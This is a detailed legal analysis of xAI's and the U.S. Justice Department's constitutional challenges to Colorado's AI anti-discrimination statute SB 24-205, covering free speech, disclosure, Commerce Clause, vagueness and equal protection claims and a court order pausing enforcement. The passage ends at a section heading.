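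xAI says it made its own choices so that Grok would be "maximally truth-seeking". One system prompt for Grok 4.1 instructs the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. In xAI's view, the fact that rival chatbots answer differently confirms that their developers are expressing different values. Some of the evidence for this is poor. xAI cites a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get fuel for a car. Only Grok answered "drive", and xAI suggests that the other three have "some form of eco-bias". It is more likely that they failed to notice that the car had to be there, and a reasoning error does not express a viewpoint.

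xAI relies heavily on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas social media laws, the majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. xAI uses *Moody* to argue that designing a model is expression, and *303 Creative* to argue that Colorado cannot change that expression for the sake of equality. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI contends that such a change triggers strict scrutiny. In a speech case, that standard requires the state to show that it chose the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest.

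David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports this reading. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* (2026), he compares a developer's decisions to those of a newspaper's editorial board. NetChoice, the technology trade group that was a party in *Moody*, also regards every stage of AI development as protected editorial judgment.

Neither precedent settles the matter. In *Moody*, the justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the judgment to an AI tool. In *303 Creative*, as Inserra acknowledges, Colorado had accepted that the designer's work was expressive. xAI would have to prove that a résumé score is also expressive.

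A bigger problem for xAI is that its duty to prevent discrimination concerned decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Grok's answers about race or gun control triggered that duty only if somebody used them to make such a decision about a Colorado resident. Governments have long restricted speech that helps carry out discrimination. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order against a newspaper that ran job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, even though the layout was an editorial choice. The majority in *303 Creative* also accepted that states may generally forbid businesses from discriminating when they sell ordinary goods and services.

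xAI still has a partial answer. Discrimination laws mostly punish whoever makes the decision, whereas SB 24-205 also put a preventive duty on the maker of a general tool. Inserra expects developers to respond by restricting lawful output as well. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, describing AI systems as "the new libraries". This comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about history, but much less so for software that ranks job applicants.

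xAI adds that users have their own right to receive what Grok writes. It cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post although its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. This is probably xAI's best reply to Barrett's question, because it does not require a human author. But a recruiter's right to read a score does not include a right to discriminate unlawfully on the basis of it.

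### The duty of care and the diversity exception

Even if designing a model is speech, xAI has to show that SB 24-205 would have made it change the design. xAI alleges that every way of meeting the duty of care involves altering the training data, the model's internal architecture or its fine-tuning. For example, it describes adding "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer". But in the same paragraph of the complaint, xAI also cites researchers who propose rewording the system prompt, which does not change the trained model. xAI regards system prompts as expression too, but it could presumably supply a reworded prompt to customers who screen résumés without changing the public chatbot.

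xAI also describes the duty as broader than it was. It writes of preventing content that "could result in disparate impact", and here it omits the word "unlawful", as Trump had done in Order 14365. The statute required only reasonable care, and a developer could arguably have provided some of it by contract, as xAI already does when it bans important decisions in its consumer terms. On the other hand, developers had to describe the measures they had taken to mitigate discrimination, and a company with nothing to describe would have struggled to show that it had been careful. The statute would probably have put some pressure on model design, but xAI does not show that it required anything like retraining Grok.

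Under the First Amendment, a law is suspect if it regulates speech based on its subject, and more so if it favors a viewpoint. xAI says Colorado's law did both. The company points out that the duty applied when Grok's output concerned job applications but not when it concerned protein folding. That is true, but laws on credit reports or job references also apply only to certain subjects, and it would be surprising if all such laws had to pass strict scrutiny.

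The accusation that Colorado takes sides rests on the law's diversity exception. xAI argues that Colorado prohibited only what the state saw as "the wrong kind of disparate impact". Inserra links this argument to *Chiles*, a 2026 decision in which eight of nine justices ruled against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy as applied to a Christian counsellor, because the ban restricted speech by viewpoint. He doesn't mention that the exception is limited to widening a pool, although xAI quotes that limit when it makes the same argument.

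A fair reply is that the exception depended on why a company offered or used a system, not on any opinion in the output. A chatbot could write essays for or against affirmative action without affecting its developer's duties. Still, this is one of xAI's better points, because if two companies both treated people differently by race when deciding who sees a job advertisement, only the one trying to increase diversity could claim the exception. If a court agreed with xAI, it might strike down only the exception, and xAI would still have to meet the duty of care.

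Under strict scrutiny, Colorado would also have to explain why existing laws were not enough. In its free-speech claim, xAI argues that civil rights, housing and credit statutes already prohibit *intentional* discrimination, so Colorado had a narrower option. But in its commerce claim, it argues that largely the same statutes already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes", so SB 24-205 added little. Plaintiffs may argue in the alternative, but the second description is closer to employment and housing law, which recognizes disparate-impact liability. That description also weakens xAI's charge that Colorado went far beyond ordinary discrimination law.

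### The compelled disclosures

xAI does not need to prove that Grok's output is speech for its second claim, because the disclosures would have been the company's own words. The parties would instead argue about how strictly a court should review them.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a weaker test to rules that make advertisers disclose factual and uncontroversial information. A state need only show that such a rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. xAI argues that this test covers only misleading advertisements. But its own examples of purely factual disclosure include appeals court rulings on calorie counts in restaurants and country-of-origin labels on meat. Governments did not impose those rules solely to correct misleading advertisements. xAI is right that the Supreme Court has never applied the test beyond such advertisements.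 In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, the justices said they were not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

xAI also argues that the disclosures "do not refer to a particular product". For the documents that went to business customers, this is wrong. Under the text that the Colorado General Assembly enacted, they covered the testing, training data and monitoring of a specific high-risk system. These are facts about a product on sale, and the weaker test could well apply to them.

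The duty to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" is more vulnerable because it requires a judgment about whether a system is likely to discriminate unlawfully, whereas the type of training data is a fact. xAI cites surveys that list dozens of ways to measure fairness, as well as lawsuits over software that screens job applicants, tenants and insurance claims. It can also rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social network against California's demand for reports on how it handled categories such as hate speech. That court covers California but not Colorado, so its decisions do not bind judges in Denver.

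In March 2026 a federal court refused xAI's request to block a California law requiring factual disclosures about AI training data, according to PPC Land. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described that case as pending before the federal appeals court. A judge in Denver could reasonably uphold Colorado's rules on data and testing while striking down those that require developers to predict discrimination.

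xAI suggests that Colorado could test models itself and publish the results, and notes that developers already publish reports on bias. The example it gives from its own work is weak. Its published reports on Grok measure sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which tells an employer nothing about how the model treats applicants of different ages or races. Testing by the state would be more useful, although it could not show what data a developer had used.

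### Colorado residents in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this a limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has passed no law. xAI makes two claims under it.

The extraterritoriality claim concerns SB 24-205's definition of a consumer, which includes Colorado residents even when they are outside the state. xAI gives the example of a health-care company with no offices in Colorado. If a Coloradan visits one of its clinics in another state and the clinic uses Grok in a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado for a product it developed in California and licensed to an out-of-state company.

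The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork its residents eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court ruled that the ban's effect on how farmers elsewhere raised their animals was not enough to strike it down. xAI relies on a footnote that distinguishes laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions "by those with no connection to the State".

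xAI does have a connection to Colorado. It pleads that it has business customers and many registered users there, and it needs those facts for standing. The statute applied only to developers "doing business in this state", a limit missing from NetChoice's objection that Colorado was regulating developers with "no in-state presence". xAI goes further and alleges that it would not matter how unforeseeable the discrimination was. For the duty of care, the Colorado General Assembly wrote the opposite, since that duty extended only to known or reasonably foreseeable risks.

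The clinic example is still a problem for Colorado, because nothing in the definition of a consumer excludes it. xAI's closest precedent is *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which a federal appeals court rejected a Minnesota law covering bullion traders' deals with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. That court's decisions do not bind federal courts in Denver either, and it ruled before *Ross*. A judge who shared its concern could also stop Colorado from applying the statute to decisions made elsewhere but leave it in force for the applicant in Pueblo.

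The undue-burden claim depends on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). If a state law treats local and outside businesses alike, a court strikes it down only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Courts also consider whether the state could have achieved the same benefits with less burden on commerce. Six justices in *Ross* kept some form of this test, but the pork producers still lost without a trial.

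xAI alleges that complying with the law would force it to change its products nationwide and perhaps retrain Grok, but it gives no dollar figure. It quotes the White House on the dangers of a patchwork of state laws, which is evidence of federal policy but not of the cost of compliance. As for the law's benefits, xAI calls discrimination by AI speculative because the legislature made no findings about it. That criticism of the legislature is fair, but the lawsuits over screening software that xAI cites elsewhere suggest that the problem is at least plausible.

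Outside lawyers and investors disagree about how strong such claims are. *Artificial Authority* (2025), written before xAI sued, used Colorado's law as a case study of a possible burden on interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI companies, considers the dormant Commerce Clause "far from dormant". In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the firm argues that some state proposals burden the rest of the country more than they benefit the state, and that model developers have few ways to reduce those burdens.

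*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, takes the other side, though it responds to Order 14365 and does not discuss xAI's suit. Around 2000, courts struck down state internet laws partly because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state. The essay cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornography sites in Texas and recognised how much the internet had changed.

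This argument weakens one of xAI's best precedents from the appeals court that covers Colorado, the 1999 decision *ACLU v. Johnson*. xAI quotes its statement that the internet, like railways and highways, needs "a cohesive national scheme of regulation". The essay may be too confident about AI, though, because making a general model behave differently in one state is harder than blocking a web page there. The task looks manageable for hiring, since an employer usually knows where the job is and where the applicant lives, and xAI could write separate instructions for that use. Without evidence that this would fail or cost a great deal, xAI would probably lose the balancing claim.

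### The undefined terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter when a law affects speech. xAI objects to a long list of terms:

- "algorithmic discrimination", including what makes a difference in treatment or impact unlawful
- "perceived" characteristics, and whose perception counts
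- "historical discrimination" and "diversity" in the diversity exception
- "substantial factor"
- "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable"
- "high-level" summaries and "general" statements
- a "credible report" of discrimination

Several of these objections are weak. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, and courts routinely apply it without a statutory definition. xAI asks whether a single consumer's report would trigger the duty to notify Weiser. It would not, because the law required the credible report to come "from a deployer", words that xAI leaves out.

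xAI's objection to "substantial factor" is mostly about breadth. It imagines a judge who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants with their law schools and grades. SB 24-205 exempted systems intended for a narrow procedural task, which seems to fit, but developers intend Grok for almost everything, so the exemption might not have covered it. The example may show that the statute reached harmless uses. A law can reach too far and still be clear, however, and xAI itself pleads without hesitation that Grok is a high-risk system. Courts are generally reluctant to hear a vagueness complaint from a company whose own conduct a law plainly covers.

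xAI's questions about history have more force, because a company relying on the diversity exception would have needed to know the answers. xAI asks whether the exception covered Irish and Italian immigrants, who faced discrimination in the nineteenth century, and how far back a company could look. It also warns that Weiser could use the uncertainty against political opponents, but does not allege that he has done so or threatened to.

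xAI's vagueness claim is probably strongest against the word "unlawful", which the legislature did not explain even though existing discrimination law sets different standards for employment, lending and health care. Weiser could have clarified the word by regulation, and the suspension gave him time to do so before xAI had to seek an injunction.

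## The Justice Department's equal protection argument

The meaning of "unlawful" matters at least as much to the Justice Department's case. The department's complaint in intervention has two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause. It alleges in count one that SB 24-205 compels companies to discriminate, and in count two that the diversity exception authorises them to. xAI had already attacked the exception in its sixth claim, so count two adds fairly little. Count one goes much further than the company did. In its complaint, xAI (2026) raised the idea mainly in a passage on interstate commerce, warning that developers "may incidentally overcorrect" and end up discriminating.

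### How the department joined the lawsuit

The department intervened under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The U.S. Code's *Intervention by Attorney General* (2024) allows the attorney general to join a federal lawsuit that someone else has brought over a denial of equal protection "on account of race, color, religion, sex or national origin", after certifying the case's public importance. The United States is then entitled to the same relief as if it had brought the suit itself. Domenico did not consider the merits of the department's claims.

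Congress passed the provision largely with segregation in mind. Its wording can also fit a company's lawsuit, though less neatly, because xAI has no race and discrimination would hurt job applicants and borrowers. The Supreme Court has let businesses raise their customers' equal protection rights, as in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), where a beer seller successfully challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for male buyers. Colorado did not object, so Domenico did not have to resolve the point.

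In paragraph 16 of its complaint, the department quotes the provision but omits the words limiting it to race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. SB 24-205 also protected people on other grounds, such as age, disability and veteran status, which would not have given the department a right to join.

The provision may also explain why the department waited for xAI to sue. Congress has let the attorney general sue over equal protection in particular settings, such as public schools, but has never granted a general power to sue. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court refused to infer one. The department's equal protection claim was therefore much safer once a private company had sued. This is a more ordinary explanation for the delay than opportunism, though both could be true.

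It also helps explain why the department made no preemption claim, despite its language about the AI race. The department could have asked to add claims beyond equal protection, but the judge could have refused. Jenner & Block note that the department did not raise the law's effects on other states either. The Justice Department's (2026) press release quotes Brett Shumate, who heads its Civil Division, as saying that success in the AI race depends on "removing barriers to innovation". That has no bearing on whether Colorado's law denies anyone equal protection, though it may be a reason for the government to care about the law. The press release does not mention the AI Litigation Task Force, so it is unclear how far the task force was involved.

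The United States is a full party to the case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a motion to intervene, an order granting it and a complaint, although some accounts call the 24 April filing a statement of interest. As a party, the United States can appeal and seek its own injunction, and xAI cannot settle the federal claims on its behalf. The department has also used the same provision in Illinois.

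### Count one, step by step

The department's argument that Colorado compels discrimination has four steps:

1. A company can be liable because its AI system produces unequal results, even if nobody intended them.
2. A company facing that liability will adjust the system until the inequality disappears.
3. To do this, it has to take race, sex or other protected traits into account when it builds or uses the system.
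4. A state that pushes companies into such adjustments is responsible for them, and must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny.

The department writes that deployers are "pressured to adjust their AI systems" and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In a passage that Proskauer (2026) quotes, the department contends that companies would have to "expressly use demographic characteristics, including race, sex, and religion". It also alleges that such adjustments distort a model's outputs, a claim that experiments can test.

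The first step of the argument overstates the law, because Weiser would also have had to show that a company had failed to take reasonable care. Polis did describe the law as regulating results "regardless of intent" when he signed it. xAI quotes that remark against the diversity exception, although the remark fits count one much better.

The department answers that companies would have had to act on a mere risk of unlawful treatment, "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". That is true, but most regulation works the same way. A factory owner, for example, has to decide which precautions are reasonable before any judge has ruled on an accident.

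The department has better support in a clause under which deployers had to review each high-risk system every year "to ensure" that it "is not causing algorithmic discrimination". The clause didn't mention reasonable care. A deployer that found algorithmic discrimination had to report it to Weiser. A cautious lawyer might well have advised a client to eliminate any gap between groups rather than find out whether it was unlawful.

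That makes the second step plausible, but it is still a prediction. SB 24-205 never took effect, so there is no record of how companies in Colorado behaved under it. Employers have faced similar liability under federal law for more than fifty years, and the worry that it encourages quotas is nearly as old. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), four justices warned that employers might adopt quotas because they would be cheaper than litigation. It is hard to know how often employers have done this, since few would admit it.

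The third step treats several different activities as one. An employer can add points for one race, change the criteria for everybody, or count how many people from each group a tool selects without changing anyone's score. Adding points by race is already illegal, because in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* adds that federal employment law explicitly bans quotas. SB 24-205 did not restrict a company's ability to comply with federal law, so an employer in Colorado could not have used the state's duty of care as an excuse for adding points by race or setting quotas.

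The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, also points out that many automated decisions, such as valuing a family's home or predicting a patient's risk of cancer, are not competitions for a fixed number of places. If a model undervalues houses in Black neighbourhoods, the company can correct the error without making anyone else's valuation less accurate. The department's argument about fixed places is therefore much stronger for hiring and admissions than for some other fields the Colorado law covers.

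Changing the criteria for everyone to narrow a racial gap remains the hard case. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a policy of this kind at Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. Officials there had wanted a more diverse intake, but the staff who assessed applications did not know the applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. In reply, the department could cite the warning in the 2023 Harvard admissions ruling that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". For count one to succeed against neutral changes, courts would have to extend that warning well beyond admissions officers who consider an applicant's race.

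*Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998) is a useful precedent for the fourth step of the department's argument. Federal regulators had compared the racial make-up of radio stations' staff with the local workforce's. The appeals court in Washington applied strict scrutiny because the comparison put pressure on stations to hire by race, even though the rules set no quota. SB 24-205 had no comparable benchmark, and that court's decisions do not bind judges in Denver. Still, the case shows that a government cannot escape strict scrutiny just by leaving the discrimination to private companies.

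### The hiring tool in paragraph 51

In paragraph 51 of its complaint, the department gives the example of a hiring tool that disadvantages white applicants. If such a tool selected 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants, the employer would have owed the white applicants the same reasonable care as anyone else, because SB 24-205 protected people on the basis of race without naming any particular race. Federal employment law also protects majority and minority groups equally. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a higher standard of proof for workers from majority groups.

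So the Colorado law protects white applicants in this example. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, that such laws force companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

The department can reply that strict scrutiny applies whichever race a classification favours, so an employer that moves ten places from Black to white applicants purely to even up the totals has discriminated. This is correct, but the employer might not have to do that. If the tool had been awarding points for being Black, the employer could remove the points, and ending a racial preference is not discrimination. If the tool gave weight to an irrelevant factor that correlated with race, the employer could drop that factor.

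The difficult case is when every criterion predicts job performance and the gap remains. Existing employment law generally allows that gap unless an equally good method would produce a smaller one. The example is a fair warning that an employer might still panic and balance its results by race, but it does not show that the statute required this.

### What "unlawful" borrows from existing law

The word "unlawful" probably means that the tests from existing discrimination law apply. In federal employment cases, the applicant generally has to identify a specific practice that causes the gap. The employer can then rely on business necessity, which Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* describes as a defence to liability. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would have a smaller effect and serve the employer equally well.

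If the word "unlawful" incorporates this defence, a company could have kept using a sound hiring tool despite its unequal results. But the legislature did not write the defence into SB 24-205, so a company relying on it would have taken some risk.

If "unlawful" incorporates existing law, the department's count one amounts to an objection to civil rights statutes that courts have applied for decades. If it does not, Colorado created a new and wider liability and count one is stronger, but the word then adds almost nothing to the statute, and courts usually try to avoid such readings.

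The federal doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma, and later also passing scores on two aptitude tests, for all but its worst-paid jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Civil Rights Act forbids such practices even if the employer does not intend to discriminate.

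Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the justices declined to read the same rule into the Constitution. They upheld a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., that Black applicants had failed about four times as often as white applicants. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* cites the case to distinguish the constitutional test, which requires intent, from the broader one in the employment statute. The decision also helps Colorado, because the Court wrote that any wider use of the impact test "should await legislative prescription", which suggests that it thought legislatures were free to adopt one.

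In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone could lead defendants to adopt quotas and would raise serious constitutional questions, reasoning similar to the department's first two steps. Because of that concern, Kennedy required plaintiffs to prove which policy caused the disparity, but he kept disparate-impact liability. A judge could treat Colorado's statute the same way.

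The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025) concludes from the precedents that disparate-impact law is "both lawful and constitutional". "Lawful" is right, but "constitutional" is too strong, because *Griggs* interpreted a statute and the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether a disparate-impact statute violates equal protection.

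### The question left open in *Ricci*

The Court came closest in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had used written and oral examinations to choose firefighters for promotion. Of the candidates for captain, 16 of 25 white firefighters passed, but only 3 of 8 Black firefighters did. The ratio of the pass rates was

37.5% ÷ 64% ≈ 0.59,

well below four-fifths. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued for intentional discrimination.

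They won five to four. As the National Law Review explains, the majority held that an employer may treat people differently by race to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A large gap in pass rates was far from enough by itself. The city also needed evidence that its exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused a better alternative.

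*Ricci* partly supports both sides. An organisation saw a racial gap, worried about being sued and took promotions away from people because of their race, which is what the department fears. But existing law provided a remedy without the justices having to strike down the disparate-impact provision. The majority also allowed employers to consider how to design a test, before giving it, so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Much of SB 24-205 concerned design and assessment before a company made any decision about a particular applicant, although the annual reviews came later.

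America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law* argues for ending disparate-impact liability and relies on *Ricci*. The majority opinion does not go that far, though Justice Antonin Scalia came closer in a concurrence that no other justice joined. He wrote that the ruling "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court would have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not require private employers to do so either. He left open that a narrower law might survive if courts used statistics only to uncover intentional discrimination.

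Count one essentially applies Scalia's argument to software. The Leadership Conference objects that Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact used the same argument while ignoring later Supreme Court decisions. The 2015 housing ruling is an obstacle, but it did not settle Scalia's question, and three of the five justices in that majority have since left the Court. The department probably has a better chance with the present justices than with those of 2015. Its chances look much worse in a district court, which has to follow existing precedent.

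The department has since taken a more cautious position on federal law. In June 2026, two months after the complaint, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office found that disparate-impact liability pushes constitutional boundaries and declared two sets of federal employment regulations unlawful, one on studies that validate hiring tests and the other on affirmative action. But it kept the disparate-impact provision itself, relying on constitutional avoidance, the practice of reading a statute narrowly so that it remains valid.

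Colorado could ask for the same treatment. If the department can read safeguards into federal employment law, a judge can arguably read them into the word "unlawful". But federal judges are more careful about narrowing state laws than federal ones, because state courts have final authority over what state laws mean. Domenico could ask the Colorado Supreme Court how to interpret the law.

### If count one succeeded

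A judge could rule for the department and strike down SB 24-205 without weakening older civil rights statutes, if the judge thought the differences between the laws were decisive. Unlike federal employment law, SB 24-205 required companies to act on risks before anyone complained, covered eight fields, and lacked an express business-necessity defence.

A ruling that followed the department's four steps as written would be much harder to limit to Colorado's law. The threat of a federal disparate-impact claim pressures employers to test their hiring tools, much as Colorado's law does, and the Fair Housing Act puts similar pressure on landlords. The Supreme Court has long applied equal protection to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment, so these federal laws could face the same challenge. Their disparate-impact rules on race would be the most vulnerable, followed by those on sex.

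Rules on age would be much safer because courts apply an easier test to age classifications. Count one would pose little threat to the accounting applicant in Pueblo if she complained that a tool marked down people over fifty. A Black applicant rejected by the same tool might no longer be able to bring a disparate-impact claim and would then have to prove intent. Intent is hard to prove when the decision came from software, because the employer may not know why the tool ranked people as it did.

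None of this would happen all at once, because a district court's decision does not bind other judges. An appeals court ruling would bind federal courts in Colorado and five nearby states, and only the Supreme Court could change the law nationally. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* tells employers to expect continued liability unless Congress revises the statute or the Supreme Court overturns *Griggs*. Count one matters well beyond AI because a Supreme Court ruling on constitutional grounds could override both the statute and the case law. Epstein Becker Green's *New Executive Order Addresses Disparate Impact Liability* points out that no executive order can do that.

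### Count two and the diversity exception

The department argues in count two that the diversity exception "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment". The strength of that argument depends on what the exception covered, and the press release's wording is noticeably broader than the statute's.

| | SB 24-205 | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| What the exception covers | Offering, licensing or using a high-risk system | "discriminatory algorithms" |
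| Required purpose | "sole purpose" | "designed to advance" |
| Permitted activity | Expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants | No such limit |
| Past wrongs | "redress historical discrimination" | "redress historic discrimination", in quotation marks |

The change from "historical" to "historic" is trivial, but without the reference to the pool, the exception would cover an employer that used software to pick Black applicants over white ones. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) repeated the broader wording on the day of the filing. In the passage Proskauer quotes from the complaint, the department also leaves out the pool and adds "(whatever that means)" after the stated purpose "to increase diversity".

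If strict scrutiny applies, Colorado would probably lose. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in university admissions, partly because the universities' goals were too vague to measure and had no clear end point. Colorado's legislature did not define diversity or say when a company would have enough of it.

*City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989) poses a problem for the other half of the exception. Richmond, Virginia, had required its main contractors to subcontract at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned businesses. The Court required specific evidence of discrimination in the local construction industry and held that a general wish to make up for past wrongs was not enough. The plan covered Aleuts, a people native to Alaska, although the city had no evidence of discrimination against them. xAI argues that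 Colorado's exception was even broader because it applied to every protected trait in all eight fields, and that the legislature made no findings to justify it.

xAI also cites *Concrete Works v. Denver* (2003), from the appeals court that covers Colorado, for the evidence a government must produce. Denver won that case after presenting studies of its construction market. So a race-conscious programme can survive in this court with enough evidence, but Colorado would have had to find that evidence after passing the law.

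Colorado's best defence is that strict scrutiny should not apply. Richmond made contractors use racial preferences, and Harvard chose among applicants by race. SB 24-205 did not require anyone to widen a pool, and anyone who does so can avoid treating individuals differently. An employer could use AI to find accountants at colleges where it had never recruited, then judge every applicant by the same criteria. Expanding the pool removes nobody from it, although existing applicants face more competition.

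That defence is weaker for an employer that shows a job advertisement only to people whom the model identifies as Black. In *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied strict scrutiny to federal rules that pressured broadcasters to direct their recruitment at minorities. Colorado's exception applied no such pressure, but the decision shows that recruitment is not automatically safe from constitutional challenge.

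The department also has to show that exempting a practice amounts to authorising it. States are generally not responsible for private discrimination that they merely fail to forbid. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), however, the Supreme Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that gave property owners a right to refuse buyers and tenants for any reason, because it encouraged racial discrimination. The Colorado exception was much weaker than that amendment because it removed liability only under SB 24-205. The employer with the racially targeted advertisement could still have faced a federal lawsuit.

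xAI describes a starker choice. It says a company could keep Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and risk penalties, or build an AI for the sole purpose of increasing diversity and escape liability. The second option did not exist for a general chatbot. The exception required the offer, licence or use of a system to have no purpose other than self-testing or expanding a pool, and xAI sells Grok for a great many purposes. A recruiter might have qualified for one particular use, but xAI could not have exempted the whole product by changing its politics.

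Count two is nonetheless easier for a court to accept than count one, because it does not require the judge to question *Griggs* or the housing ruling. But winning on it would achieve less, because Colorado law presumes that the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one provision. The department would probably have to win on count one to invalidate the whole law on equal protection grounds.

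## What the court ordered and what Colorado changed

No judge has ruled on any of the arguments in the two detailed challenges to SB 24-205, and Colorado has not yet answered them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's published docket has 25 numbered entries from 9 April to 2 October 2026, the last of which records a lawyer's withdrawal. Weiser had until 12 June to respond to xAI's complaint, but Chung suspended that deadline in April.

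### The intervention and the 27 April order

Domenico let the Justice Department join the case on 24 April, the day it applied, in a one-paragraph order. The department had a statutory right to join and had applied promptly, so the quick ruling does not show that he sympathized with its case. Weiser did not object, but that means little because an objection would very probably have failed.

That same day, xAI and Weiser asked the court to pause the lawsuit. The Justice Department then filed a revised joint request, which Chung granted on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) has three main terms:

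- Weiser may not start enforcement, or open an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming motion for a preliminary injunction. This applies to SB 24-205 and to any law from the same legislative session that replaces or amends it.
- xAI must file that motion, with an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days of Colorado's final adoption of rules.
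- All other deadlines wait until the court has ruled on the motion.

Chung applied a five-part test from *String Cheese Incident v. Stylus Shows* (2006), which judges in Denver use when deciding whether to pause a lawsuit. The test covers the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, the burden on the defendant, the court's convenience, the interests of outsiders and the public interest. Which side is likely to win is not a factor. Chung found that a pause would not harm anyone outside the case. That was easy to accept in April, when SB 24-205 had not taken effect, but it is harder to accept from 1 January 2027, when the replacement law gives people rights that only the attorney general can enforce.

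If a company breaks the new law in March 2027 and xAI loses its motion in June, the order still bars the attorney general from acting on the March violation. An ordinary preliminary injunction might offer less protection, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether a state can penalise conduct that took place under an injunction that a higher court later overturns. However, Chung suspended only enforcement, so the law's duties still apply. The order also does not affect lawsuits under other statutes, such as Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law.

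The order bars enforcement over "alleged violations" without specifying whose, so this protection is not limited to xAI. The law firm Baker McKenzie treats the order as a general pause, as did Bloomberg Government the day after Chung signed it. But ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026), an article on an AI website, describes Weiser's promise as covering xAI alone.

The general reading, which also protects other companies, is clearly better than the narrower one, because the Justice Department joined the agreement and wanted to block the whole statute. The narrower reading has some support. xAI had asked the court to protect only itself, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. But that case concerned orders imposed on an unwilling government, and Weiser agreed to this one. Any other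 company that relies on the general reading still depends on an agreement that it did not negotiate and that the parties could ask the court to change.

The order also makes the six-month gap between the two laws much less important, because it stops Weiser, the only enforcer, from acting on any violation from those months. Morrison Foerster (2026), like Ropes & Gray, wrote that the old law would not take effect, but companies now have little reason to care whether that is right.

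### What SB 26-189 repealed and kept

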